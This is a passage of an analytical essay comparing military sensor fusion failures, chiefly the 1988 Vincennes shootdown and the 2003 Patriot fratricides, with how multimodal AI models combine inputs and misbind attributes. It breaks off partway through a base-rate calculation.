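# Lessons from military sensor fusion failures for multimodal AI judgment in high-stakes settings

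## How sensor fusion turns signals into an identification

Sensor fusion means combining data from several sensors or records into one estimate of what and where an object is. Air defence depends on it because radar can show that something is flying towards a ship at a certain height and speed, but not whose it is. Crews add radio replies, intercepted signals, flight plans and reports from other units until someone can label the object, and the label is sometimes wrong. In 1988 the crew of an American cruiser, the USS *Vincennes*, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, and in 2003 American Patriot missile batteries in the Iraq war destroyed a British jet and an American one.

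Multimodal AI models take several kinds of input, such as text, images and video, and reason over them together. This task is broadly similar to sensor fusion, and armed forces already use some of these models for analysis. How much we can learn about them from past sensor fusion failures depends on how similar the two kinds of system are internally.

### From an echo to a decision to fire

*Who Goes There* (1993), a study of friendly fire by the Office of Technology Assessment, then a research agency of the US Congress, gives a good public account of the older identification systems. It divides an attack into detection, classification, the decision to attack and the attack itself. In practice, air defence involves more steps.

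Suppose an aircraft comes within radar range of a warship. The radar sends out a pulse, and some of the energy bounces off the aircraft and returns. A signal processor automatically records any returning energy above a threshold as a detection, with a direction, distance and time. An engineer chooses the threshold. If it is too low, the processor also detects birds and waves, and if it is too high, it misses small aircraft. These measurements do not yet identify the aircraft. A typical pulse lasts about a microsecond, in which radio waves travel some 300 metres, so the aircraft shows up as a blob.

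After a few sweeps, a tracking program (or an operator, by hand) opens a track, which is the system's running record of one detected object's position, speed and height, along with an identity label that is blank at this point.

The system must then assign each later signal to the right track, a step engineers call association. Software does most of this. On each sweep, the program predicts where the aircraft should be, draws a region around that point and gives the track whichever detection falls inside. If the region contains two detections or none, a choice has to be made. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that American radar planes can sometimes follow an enemy aircraft from takeoff. Few people would dispute the label "enemy" for an aircraft that left an enemy runway, but that label depends entirely on an unbroken record. If the aircraft flies behind a mountain, the radar loses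 it, and when an echo reappears, nothing in the echo shows where the aircraft came from. Association also covers signals other than radar echoes, such as transponder replies and reports from other ships, and the *Vincennes* disaster involved an error in associating signals of this kind.

Identification assigns a label to a track, using all the information attached to it. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Airspace Control* (2024) allows four labels: friendly, neutral, hostile or unknown. It distinguishes cooperative identification, which relies on the aircraft to answer a query or announce itself, from non-cooperative identification, which relies on a characteristic signature in images, sounds or emissions. A third method, procedural identification, compares the aircraft's height, speed and route with what the airspace plan permits. A computer may propose a label by applying classification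 criteria, which are preset rules for labelling a track as a type of object, but the officer or unit with "identification authority" makes the formal decision.

Each method gives only part of an identification. For example, radar waves that reflect off the spinning blades of a jet engine come back with a slight shift in frequency that is characteristic of the engine. This identifies the engine but not necessarily the aircraft, since the Boeing 757 airliner and the C-17 military transport use the same one. The U.S. Air Force's *Counterair Operations* (2019) distinguishes three levels of identification: whose side the object is on, what type of platform it is, and what it intends. People infer intent from behaviour because no sensor measures it.

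The display then shows the track as a symbol with a few numbers beside it. Its designers decided long before what to leave out, and the symbol usually omits the evidence for the label. A track that three good sources mark as hostile can therefore look exactly like one that a single doubtful source marks as hostile. Data links copy the track to other ships, aircraft and headquarters, where people receive the label without ever having had the evidence.

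Commanders receive reports by voice or text in a fixed vocabulary, which the ALSSA Center's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Multi-Service Brevity Codes* (2025) sets out for the American services. To ask for an aircraft's identity, a person uses the word "declare". The answer "bogey" means the identity is unknown. "Bandit" means an enemy, positively identified under the criteria in force, but does not imply authority to engage. Each answer must include a full position or a track number, as a precaution against applying it to the wrong aircraft.

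The decision to fire comes last. The commander weighs the label, the report, the aircraft's behaviour and the time left against the rules of engagement, the orders that state when a force may fire. The commander may fire, issue a warning or wait, and even an aircraft identified with certainty as hostile may be out of range. The area air defence commander may delegate authority to engage as far down as a radar control centre. How much a person decides varies with the weapon and with the people who run it. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, Patriot crews may now engage aircraft only in manual mode, in which a person makes the decision, but typically leave ballistic missiles to the automatic mode. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, compared the Army's management of Patriot with the Navy's management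 of Aegis, the combat system aboard the *Vincennes*, and concluded that organisations can use the same technology in very different ways.

Misidentification is only one way this process can fail. Of 58 cases of direct-fire friendly fire in the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam, US Army analysts attributed 26 percent to misidentification and 45 percent to poor coordination.

### Identification friend or foe

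Identification friend or foe (IFF) carries more weight than the other signals in the chain. It is a radio query that a friendly or civil aircraft's transponder answers with a code. The interrogator's antenna points the same way as the radar and sends its query along the beam at 1.03 gigahertz. The transponder replies in all directions at 1.09 gigahertz. Equipment on the ship then infers which aircraft's track the reply belongs to, mainly from where the beam was pointing when the reply arrived.

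Each type of code is called a mode. In the older modes, the gap between two pulses in the query sets the mode: 3 microseconds for Mode 1, 5 for Mode 2 and 8 for Mode 3. Civil aviation also uses Mode 3, under the name Mode A. The reply has twelve time slots, each with or without a pulse, so there are 2¹² = 4,096 possible codes. None of this is secret, and anyone with a civil transponder can send a Mode 3 code, so a Mode 3 reply is weak evidence of good intentions.

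Encrypted modes are far better evidence. The Office of Technology Assessment described Mode 4, in which the query carries a cipher of up to 32 pulses and the transponder ignores any query that fails the check. Mode 5 has since replaced it in NATO. To pass as a friend, an enemy would need the key, a usable recording of a valid reply, or luck, so a valid encrypted reply is strong evidence of a friend, provided it came from the aircraft in question.

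A missing reply has many more explanations. The transponder may have failed, or the crew may have loaded the wrong key. The aircraft may be neutral, or it may belong to an ally without the equipment. When NATO issued its 2024 doctrine, Denmark stated that some of its aircraft, ships and radars still lacked Mode 5. The pilot may also have switched the transponder off. Several experienced pilots told the Office of Technology Assessment that in Vietnam they did so as soon as they entered enemy airspace, because they feared that its replies to queries would give them away. The agency concluded that question-and-answer systems identify friends and leave everyone else unknown.

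Practice has often been harsher. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Friend or Foe* (1989) describes a world in which the burden of proof rests on the aircraft, and one that fails to prove itself friendly will almost certainly be treated as hostile and fired on. It is a mistake to infer from that failure that the aircraft is hostile, but treating it as hostile can still make sense as a rule for action, because shooting down a friendly aircraft and letting a hostile one through may do very different amounts of harm.

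### False alarms, misses and the odds

A false alarm is calling a harmless object a threat, and a miss is failing to identify a real threat. With the same evidence, a stricter rule for calling something a threat produces fewer false alarms but more misses.

Shooting down a friendly aircraft is equally bad at sea and over land, but missing an attacker is worse when defending an aircraft carrier than when defending a wide stretch of land. One attacker that gets through can put the carrier out of action for a long time, so in wartime the US Navy assumed that an approaching aircraft was hostile unless it could show otherwise. Over land, an intruder that slips past one layer of defence meets the next, so fighter pilots assumed that an unknown aircraft might be friendly until they had positive evidence against it.

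A little algebra makes the point exact. Let *p* be the probability that the aircraft is hostile. Holding fire has an expected cost of *p* × (cost of a miss), and firing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × (cost of a false alarm). Firing is the cheaper course when

*p* / (1 − *p*) > cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss.

The left-hand side is the odds that the aircraft is hostile. For the carrier the right-hand side is small, so fairly modest odds are enough to justify shooting. The rule determines when to act on a belief, not whether the belief is correct. A crew that takes "shoot if silent" to mean "silent, therefore hostile" has confused the two.

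The odds themselves should come from Bayes' rule, which in odds form is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds are the odds that an object is hostile before any evidence about it is considered. They follow from the base rate, the share of hostile objects among all those observed. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the object is hostile than if it is not.

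If one aircraft in 100 is hostile, the prior odds that an aircraft is hostile are 1 to 99. If hostile aircraft fail to give a valid reply 99 percent of the time and harmless ones 5 percent of the time, the likelihood ratio for no valid reply is 0.99/0.05, or about 20. This raises the odds to 20 to 99, or roughly 1 to 5, so about five out of six aircraft that give no valid reply are harmless. A valid reply has a likelihood ratio of 0.01/0.95, or about 1/95, which lowers the odds to about 1 to 9,400, so an aircraft that gives one is almost certainly harmless.

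These numbers are invented, and the real ones shift with circumstances. If nine friendly pilots in ten switch their transponders off, as those pilots over Vietnam did, the ratio for silence drops to 0.99/0.90, or 1.1, and silence is almost no evidence that an aircraft is hostile. The prior odds can also be much lower than 1 to 99. Brookings cites 4,000 friendly aircraft for each enemy missile in the first month of the 2003 war. People also adjust their priors without being aware of it. In training exercises, air defence gunners who had just come under "hostile" attack were much more likely to judge the next aircraft hostile, though nobody had taught them to.

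To combine several pieces of evidence, the calculation multiplies their likelihood ratios, which is valid only if the sources err independently. NATO applies a rough version of the same idea in its instruction to operators, who must not rely on interrogator data alone and should match it with at least one more source.

### How a multimodal model combines its inputs

An engineered fusion system can do almost exactly this arithmetic. It may store a likelihood ratio for each type of evidence, or a list of rules with limits on speed, height and angle of descent. Somebody chose those numbers, and after an accident an investigator with access to the system can find the rule that labelled a jet as a missile and ask whether it was reasonable.

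A multimodal model has no such list. A vision-language model, for example, takes images and text and answers in text. Suppose it receives an aerial photograph and a typed report. Software splits the report into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each one with a long list of numbers. It also cuts the photograph into small square patches, which an image encoder turns into lists of the same length. In the common design, one network then processes the lists from both sources as a single sequence.

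Inside the network, layer after layer updates each token by mixing in information from others, an operation that researchers call attention. In simplified form, the update to token *i* is

Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ *v*ⱼ,

where *v*ⱼ is the information that token *j* supplies and the weights *a*ᵢⱼ are positive and add up to 1. The network computes these weights afresh for every input, using parameters that it acquired in training, and it does so many times over in every layer. At the end it produces probabilities for the next token of its answer.

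No single number in the model shows how much the photograph counted relative to the report. A researcher can print the attention weights, but after a few layers a token that began as a word already contains information from the picture, so the weight on "text" tokens is a poor measure of reliance on the text. The better method is to keep the report, swap the photograph and see whether the answer changes. That gives a result for those inputs, but a different photograph or a reworded report may give another. The model also has no separate place for the prior. An operator's remark that an attack is likely enters the same sequence as the evidence, and nothing in the design forces the model to treat it as a prior.

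The contrast with engineered systems is real, but people can exaggerate it. Large military systems contain many rules, which can interact in ways nobody foresaw, and some use learned classifiers for single steps. The Patriot's makers could inspect its rules, but the rules still failed in 2003. Written rules are an advantage mostly after a failure, when engineers can change a rule and work out much of what the change will do. Retraining a network to correct one error can alter its answers elsewhere, and engineers can find out where only by running new tests.

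The model's place in the chain also matters. Early fusion combines raw or nearly raw measurements, while late fusion combines the verdicts that each sensor's own processing has already reached. A network that took in radar echoes, infrared images and intercepted signals together would do early fusion. It might find a faint pattern that every single-sensor system would discard, but it would need training examples from those same sensors, including examples of real attackers, which are scarce.

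A general-purpose model that receives a screenshot of the tactical display, a list of tracks and an intelligence summary is doing late fusion, however thoroughly it blends the tokens internally. (Machine-learning researchers also call this blending of tokens "early fusion".) Association is finished before the model gets its input. If the tracking software has attached a military code to an airliner, the model receives a line of text with the code next to the track number, and no radar echo to check it against. Current general-purpose models take in text, pictures and sound rather than radar pulses, so they would most naturally occupy this position in an air defence system.

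### What accident reports leave out

Much of the public knowledge of failures in this chain comes from accident investigations, which start only after something has gone wrong. Accident reports therefore supply only half of the likelihood ratio used in Bayes' rule. Suppose that nine out of ten crews who shot down a friendly aircraft had been short of time. To tell whether haste was to blame, we would also need to know what share of the crews who identified their aircraft correctly were short of time, and hardly anyone writes up those cases.

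The friendly fire rate can vary greatly with the choice of denominator. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in combat, or 24 percent. As a share of the 20,000 or more enemy dead, the same 35 deaths are well under one percent. The Office of Technology Assessment considered neither measure adequate by itself, and neither includes the times when someone correctly held fire.

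Many failures are never reported. Military historians long assumed that friendly fire caused about 2 percent of casualties, but wherever good records survived from the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam, the figure was 12 percent or more. The apparent jump in the 1991 Gulf War came partly from better evidence, because only American tanks fired depleted uranium shells, which leave a detectable trace that made their mistakes undeniable. Failures to engage an enemy are even harder to confirm. After the same war, some people alleged that over-strict IFF requirements had let an Iraqi fighter escape and later shoot down an American jet. The Defense Department believed, but was not certain, that a ground-launched missile had destroyed the jet.

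The service that fired often writes the report, and it also holds the recordings and has a reputation to protect. The US Navy, for example, conducted the main inquiry into the *Vincennes*. In 1991 the Marine Corps readily admitted that friendly fire had occurred but was reluctant to identify which deaths it had caused. The 2003 loss of the British jet is a partial exception, because the Royal Air Force, whose crew had died, held its own inquiry.

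A careful accident report can still establish that a particular mechanism operated, and trace it almost second by second, but not how common the mechanism is. Exercises are better for that because observers can also record the engagements that went well. Data from the US Army's National Training Center showed that tank crews made fewer friendly-fire errors as the range shortened, but that the errors became frequent again in the confusion of fighting at very close range. Tests of AI models have the same advantage because testers count right answers as well as wrong ones, though usually on tasks where nobody is in danger.

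## Matching a signal to the wrong aircraft

On 3 July 1988, Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, on the Iranian side of the Strait of Hormuz, on a scheduled flight to Dubai. About seven minutes later, two missiles from the USS *Vincennes* hit the Airbus A300 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's sensors had tracked the aircraft correctly throughout, recording a civil transponder code and a steady climb. But the captain, Will Rogers, had heard that it was sending an Iranian fighter's code and descending towards his ship.

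Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry and had the ship's data tapes. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), which contains his findings and his superiors' comments, compares the tapes with the crew's testimony. The tapes include the sensor readings and most operators' button presses, but not what the captain and his closest advisers called up on their consoles.

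### How a military code reached an airliner's track

The *Vincennes* was already fighting Iranian gunboats when its radar picked up the aircraft 47 nautical miles away at 10:17 local time. An operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy", as standing orders required for every radar contact from Iran. Civil and military aircraft shared the airport it had left, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there. The flight was also 27 minutes late, which made it harder to match when the identification supervisor checked the airline timetable.

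The crew could see transponder replies in two ways. The ship's combat system, Aegis, automatically queried tracks about once a minute and filed each reply under a track number. Some operators also had a separate panel, the remote control indicator, which showed replies from inside a "range gate", a window the operator placed over the area of interest. A reply on this panel did not necessarily belong to any track in the system, so the operator had to decide which aircraft had sent it.

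As the airliner left the runway, the identification supervisor selected its symbol on his screen, with the gate over Bandar Abbas. He kept the symbol selected for almost 90 seconds. It moved towards the ship with the aircraft, but the gate stayed over Bandar Abbas because an operator had to move it by hand. The supervisor was now seeing the airliner's symbol alongside replies from the airfield it had left.

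Normally this would have mattered little, because an aircraft parked that far away is below a ship's radio horizon. That morning, however, a layer of air reaching up to about 485 feet was bending radio waves along the surface, an effect called ducting, so the ship could pick up signals from much further away than usual.

At about 10:20 the supervisor saw code 1100 in Mode II, a military mode. Intelligence had linked that code to Iranian F-14s. He announced a possible F-14 to all stations, and another operator tagged the track "F-14" on the large screens. By then the airliner was 34 miles from the ship, 13 miles closer than when the radar first detected it. After this report, the tactical information coordinator, who helped maintain the air picture, queried the aircraft again and got only a Mode III reply, but the F-14 label stayed on the track.

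Fogarty concluded from the data that the supervisor had attached the code to the wrong track. The source of the code is less certain. Fogarty thought a fighter or a C-130 transport on the ground could have sent it. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, called this plausible but wrote that nobody could verify the source. The evidence that the airliner did not send the code is much stronger. The combat system received only Mode III, code 6760, from the airliner between take-off and impact, and the manufacturer told investigators that it had never delivered an Airbus with Mode II.

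The more likely a code is to have come from somewhere else, the less it helps identify the aircraft it is matched to. Suppose that an F-14 would show code 1100 half the time. An airliner never sends that code, so a crew can see it against an airliner's track only by picking it up from somewhere else, which happens with probability *m*. The likelihood ratio is then about 0.5/*m*. The code multiplies the odds of a fighter by 50 if *m* is 1 in 100, but by only about 5 if ducting and a gate left over a military airfield raise *m* to 1 in 10. These numbers are invented, but the real *m* was certainly higher than usual that morning, and nobody seems to have allowed for it.

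The ship's radio warnings also created an association problem for the pilot. The crew addressed some warnings on the military distress frequency to an "Iranian F-14". On the civil frequency, they addressed an unknown aircraft and gave its course, speed and height, so any pilot listening had to work out whether they meant him. The pilot of Flight 655 would have recognised code 6760 because he had set it himself, but only the last challenge on the civil frequency, from the frigate USS *Sides*, included it. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy to monitor that frequency, so the code may have made no difference.

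### The reported descent

By the time Rogers decided to fire, what he had heard differed from the recordings in several respects.

| | What the ship's sensors recorded | What the captain heard |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder | Mode III, code 6760, throughout | Mode II, code 1100: an F-14 |
| Height | A continuous climb, from 900 feet at first detection to 13,500 at impact | A climb until about 15 miles, then a descent |
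| Speed | A gradual rise, from 334 knots at 34 miles to 385 at 10 miles | Increasing |
| Position | About 3 miles from the centre of an airway 20 miles wide | Off its route and moving into an attack position |
| Radar emissions | None detected | None, though an F-14 can fly with its radar off |

Captain Rogers received correct altitudes until about 10:23:45. The tactical information coordinator then began to report that the aircraft was descending, although the coordinator's own screen would have shown it climbing. Rogers turned the firing key at 10:24:05, which investigators estimated was 20 to 30 seconds after the first of these reports.

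Fogarty suggested that the coordinator had swapped range and height, or had read out ranges that others took for heights. The numbers fit this well. At 12 miles the aircraft was at 12,370 feet, so "twelve" would have been a sensible answer for either range or height. As the aircraft came closer, someone who mistook its range in miles for its height in thousands of feet would have inferred a descent of 1,000 feet per mile, which is the rate that Crist says the coordinator reported. The coordinator recalled a steady 11,000 feet between 15 and 11 miles, and then 10,000 feet at 10 miles, where the recorded height was 12,950 feet.

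Other crew members remembered the aircraft being at 7,700 or 7,800 feet shortly before the launch. The airliner passed through 7,800 feet 33 seconds after the first missile hit it, as the wreckage fell. Fogarty explained one man's recollection this way, and the same may be true of several others. If so, some of the testimony about a descent came from real readings that the crew remembered as earlier than they were.

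Fogarty consulted a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who proposed "scenario fulfillment," in which the coordinator accepted that the aircraft was an attacking F-14 and then unconsciously altered what he saw to match. This is compatible with a swap of range and height, because a man who expects an attack is less likely to notice that he has read the wrong number. But scenario fulfillment is hard to test, and the numerical fit is better evidence of a swap.

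### The track number that changed hands

Rogers later offered a different explanation, that the descent was real but belonged to another aircraft. Kristen Dotterway, an Air Force officer, examined this explanation in her Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (1992), and concluded that he was right about the second aircraft.

Each ship on the data link had its own block of track numbers. The *Vincennes* first gave the airliner number 4474, while the *Sides* reported it as 4131. The *Vincennes*'s computer merged the two tracks under 4131 and released 4474 for reuse, without alerting the operators. According to Rogers, the destroyer USS *Spruance* then assigned 4474 to an American A-6 attack aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, and a British ship, HMS *Manchester*, passed that track into the link. When the airliner was 20 miles away, Rogers asked, "What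 is 4474 doing?" Someone typed in the number instead of selecting the symbol on the screen and answered that the aircraft was descending from 12,000 feet at 459 knots.

Much of this did happen. Dotterway had to rely on Rogers for the renumbering because the censored copy of the report that the Department of Defense released omits the relevant link messages. The fuller copy includes them. At 10:18 the *Vincennes* replaced track number 4474 with 4131, and at 10:21 the *Manchester* transmitted 4474 as the track number of a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles to the south-east. At 10:22 an operator at a fire-control console on the *Vincennes* called up 4474 for five seconds, and his screen would have shown an aircraft 110 miles away, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots.

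Fogarty had ruled out a "track crossover" because no two aircraft on the link shared the number 4131. That is true, but it does not answer Rogers's point about 4474.

The timing is a much bigger problem for Rogers's account. 4474 dropped out of the system forty seconds after the operator called it up. It was therefore gone from the system by about 10:23:45, when the coordinator's reports to the captain were only beginning to go wrong. The coordinator also testified that he had noticed the change to 4131 while the aircraft was still more than 30 miles away, so he is unlikely to have typed the old number.

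Dotterway's statistics do not solve this problem. She collected 18 remembered heights and removed half of them, mainly those that agreed with the tapes. The correlation between height and time in the rest was −0.84, which indicates a clear descent, compared with −0.49 for the full set. But removing the memories of a climb will make almost any collection look like a descent. Six of the nine she kept date from 10:24, when the A-6's data were no longer in the system. One came from an operator who said his console did not display height, so he must have heard the figure from someone else. The heights she removed include the coordinator's 10,000 feet at 10 miles, which is the best clue to what he was doing.

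The reassigned number may still explain part of the confusion. Two crew members remembered speeds of 445 and 450 knots, which the airliner never reached but which are close to the A-6's 448. Someone may also have looked up 4474 at one of the command consoles whose use the tapes did not record, and an early, mistaken mention of a descent would have made later ones easier to believe. Rogers described the number as one piece of the puzzle, but it cannot be the main source of the reports he heard in the last 20 seconds.

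### The system, the crew and the captain

Admiral William Crowe, then Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement that Aegis had performed as designed and that the F-14 label was not a critical error. He argued that without the label, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" and the crew would probably have treated it the same way. It was approaching from a military airfield during a battle and did not answer warnings. An attacker can send a civil code or no code at all. Orders revised after an Iraqi aircraft hit the USS *Stark* in 1987 also made clear that commanders did not have to wait for the first shot.

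The captain's conduct offers some support for this. He had the label and permission to fire at 20 miles, but the label alone was not enough for him, and he held off because the ship had detected no fighter radar.

But the regional commander who gave permission listed the F-14 identification among his reasons. The rules of engagement required positive identification before firing, except against an aircraft that showed hostile intent or had committed a hostile act, and it is easier to read intent into a fighter's movements than an unknown aircraft's. Crist thought that the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Fogarty wrote that if Rogers had relied only on the combat system's data, he might not have fired.

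Crowe also made the wrong comparison. He asked what would have happened if the crew had not had the false code, rather than if they had had the true one. A report that the aircraft was sending only a civil code while climbing through 12,000 feet inside an airway would have lowered the odds that it was hostile, though it would not have proved it harmless. Two radar operators on the *Sides* thought it was a civil flight, and their captain judged it no threat to his own ship. On the *Vincennes*, one officer stood up and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge it.

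The system "performed as designed", but that does not mean the design was good. The four large screens in front of the captain could not show height as it changed. Height appeared as a number on small displays at individual consoles, so people had to remember the previous number to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. The screen in front of the captain's air-defence adviser showed the 20-mile-wide airway as a single, slightly misplaced line, which made an airliner inside the airway look as if it had strayed. Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider showing height on the large screens and find a way to make the range gate follow the selected track. Crowe added that the screens should indicate whether an aircraft was ascending or descending.

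Crist put more of the blame on the adviser, who passed on the reports of a descent without looking at the display in front of him, which would have shown him that the aircraft was climbing. This criticism is fair but incomplete, because the adviser was also the ship's main radio contact with the regional command, and Fogarty found that doing both jobs had reduced his ability to assess the aircraft independently. Crist's command censured one officer, whose name the Department of Defense blacked out, but the Secretary of Defense had the censure withdrawn.

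Rogers learned of the threat less than four minutes before he decided to fire and spent most of that time on the gunboats, so he could hardly have checked every report himself. His earlier decisions are more open to criticism. He had moved his best air-defence officer to the seat beside him, and an inexperienced officer filled the coordinating post that should have provided a second check. Crist accepted that this had weakened the team but thought that Rogers could not have foreseen it. The ship also entered Iranian territorial waters during the gun battle. The rules allowed this in pursuit of an attacker who still posed an imminent threat, and Fogarty judged that Rogers had applied them correctly, but the pursuit partly explains why Rogers had so little attention to spare.

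### Attributes on the wrong object

Vision-language models can make a similar mistake within a single picture. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) connects it to the "binding problem" in the study of perception, which is how the brain recombines each object's colour, shape and position after processing them separately. When this fails, a person shown a red circle and a blue square may see a blue circle and a red square. A multimodal model processes all the patches of an image in parallel, with no explicit step that selects one location at a time, so it may detect "red", "sphere" and "left" correctly but combine them wrongly.

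The paper sorts models' false descriptions by the step that fails. A model may report an object that is not there, which need not involve binding. It may also give a real attribute to the wrong object, misstate where an object is, or reverse a relation, as in "the pants are wearing the man". If Fogarty is right about the source of the code, the supervisor on the *Vincennes* made an attribute error by matching a real code to a real aircraft that had not sent it.

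Binding attributes to objects is harder when the objects are alike. Confusing one truck in a row with another matters more to an image analyst than the odder mistake of confusing a truck's colour with a tree's. *Diagnosing Dense Same-Class Attribute Misbinding in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) introduces InstaBind-Lite, which tests binding in groups of objects of the same class. In one task, the model is given an object's position and must name an attribute, such as the colour of a person's top. In another, it is given the attribute and must name the position. In a third, it must judge whether a statement that pairs the two is true.

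The test also records what kind of wrong answer the model gives. Suppose five people wear five different colours and the model can choose from ten. If it errs at random, on average 4 out of 9 wrong answers will name a colour worn by someone else in the picture. If nearly all its wrong answers do, the model is detecting the colours but assigning them to the wrong people, or at least guessing among the ones it has detected. Ordinary accuracy scores don't distinguish these errors from random ones.

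The same distinction is useful on a warship. Several of the *Vincennes*'s crew remembered the airliner's Mode III code as 6675 instead of 6760. Fogarty attributed this to imperfect recall, and no change to the range gate would have prevented that error. But code 1100 probably came from another aircraft nearby, and a range gate that moved with the track would have been a good remedy.

The two cases differ in where the error occurs. On the *Vincennes*, the automatic system associated the transponder replies correctly throughout, and the error was made by a person using a manual panel. The correct code remained on file under the correct track number, where anyone could have checked it. When a vision-language model assigns a colour to the wrong object, the automatic part has failed, and the model keeps no separate table of objects and attributes that a user could check the answer against. Because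 there is no single part to adjust, developers have to retrain the model or add a separate program that isolates each object before asking the model about it.

The two tasks also differ in what the input contains. A photograph shows where each colour belongs, so a model that misplaces one has failed to use information in its input. The number 1100 on the supervisor's panel did not show which aircraft had sent it, so studying the panel more closely would not have helped.

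A model could in principle also attribute details from one image to another. When it compares yesterday's photograph of an airfield with today's, it typically keeps the two apart using only markers and positions in its input, which it learned to use in training. This risk is an inference from the design, which doesn't show how often such mix-ups happen. The reassigned track number suggests a similar risk in text. A model reading the ship's message log would find 4474 assigned to an airliner at 10:17 and to an A-6 at 10:21. It would have to notice from the timing and the aircraft's positions that the number had been reassigned, as the crew of the *Vincennes* had to.

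## Classification rules and the rarity of real threats

In the two Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the false label came from the computer, whereas on the *Vincennes* a person had attached a false code to a track that the computer had recorded correctly. Patriot is an American ground-based missile system that sorts tracks into types, such as aircraft or ballistic missile, and shows its crew a symbol for each. Twice in the first two weeks of the Iraq war, it showed a missile where there was none, and the resulting shootdowns killed three airmen.

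### The British Tornado

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, investigated Patriot's performance in the war. Patriot was assigned to defend against Iraqi ballistic missiles, not aircraft, but its crews could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions.

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, the Royal Air Force Tornado ZG710 had just begun its descent towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot crew on the ground saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The crew had about a minute to decide. They sent an IFF query, got no reply and fired. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF inquiry, traces the symbol to the classification criteria in Patriot's computer. These criteria were very broad because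 they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a Tornado coming in to land met them.

The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. This seems right, because each extra type of missile a rule covers makes a harmless aircraft more likely to match it, and covering a missile the enemy doesn't have gains nothing. A tighter rule would have depended on good intelligence about Iraq's weapons, but so did the rest of the campaign. The location added to the risk, because friendly jets routinely descend near an airfield.

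A reply in Mode 4, the encrypted mode, would have prevented the wrong label, but the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not show. The Patriot battery had also not loaded the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, though a power failure affecting the whole transponder would have prevented a Mode 1 reply too.

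The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought they would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder if they had had a wider view of the airspace. The Tornado was following the published speeds and heights for its return. If the crew had waited, the aircraft's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it.

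According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command blamed the failed transponder and found no negligence by the crew. The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, five of them on the Patriot side. The British explanation is better because the failed transponder explains why the Tornado could not identify itself as friendly, but not why it looked like a missile.

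### The American F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before any missile was launched. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who studied the shootdowns for the Army, describes the arrangement in *Patriot Wars*. Batteries left their computers in automatic mode but switched their launchers to standby, so nothing could fire until someone switched a launcher back to ready.

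On 2 April, Patriot reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters wanted only to prepare and ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Patriot's newer interceptor, the PAC-3, switches on its own seeker as it nears its target. The seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its carrier, and the interceptor killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. In his last e-mail home, White had named Patriot missiles as one of his top concerns (UPI, 2003).

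The Defense Science Board confirmed that Patriot had classified one of the two aircraft as a ballistic missile, but warned that the data were often too thin to establish exact causes. In *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, the physicist Theodore Postol proposed a mechanism for the false track, involving two similar radars tracking one aircraft. A radar calculates range from the delay between its own pulse and the echo. If it times an echo of the other radar's pulse against its own pulse, it gets the wrong range and shows a target in empty sky. A timing error of a ten-thousandth of a second moves the target by 15 kilometres. The coalition had about 60 Patriot batteries in the region, and MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) quotes the defence analyst John Pike as saying that the Army had never planned to operate so many so close together.

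The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports a different account from Central Command, in which two batteries and a command centre all mistook White's jet for an Iraqi missile, and the centre ordered the launch. Postol's mechanism could partly reconcile the two accounts, since a ghost target made from the jet's own echoes would be both a false track and a misidentified aircraft. Their versions of the order are harder to reconcile. Central Command ultimately punished nobody, but Hawley reports that an Army board wanted to reprimand the director for failing to abort the missile in flight. If the director had deliberately ordered the launch, the board would presumably have criticised that, so Hawley's version seems more likely.

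There was nearly a third disaster on 25 March, when a Patriot radar tracked an American F-16. The pilot mistook the radar for an enemy one and fired at it. He hit the radar but injured no one.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

In 30 days, Patriot crews engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. The Board judged eight of the nine interceptions successful and the ninth probably so. This excellent record measures only how well Patriot dealt with real missiles.

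Suppose the classification criteria catch 99 percent of missiles and mislabel only 0.1 percent of aircraft. On average they then produce

0.99 × 9 ≈ 9 true missile labels and 0.001 × 41,000 = 41 false ones.

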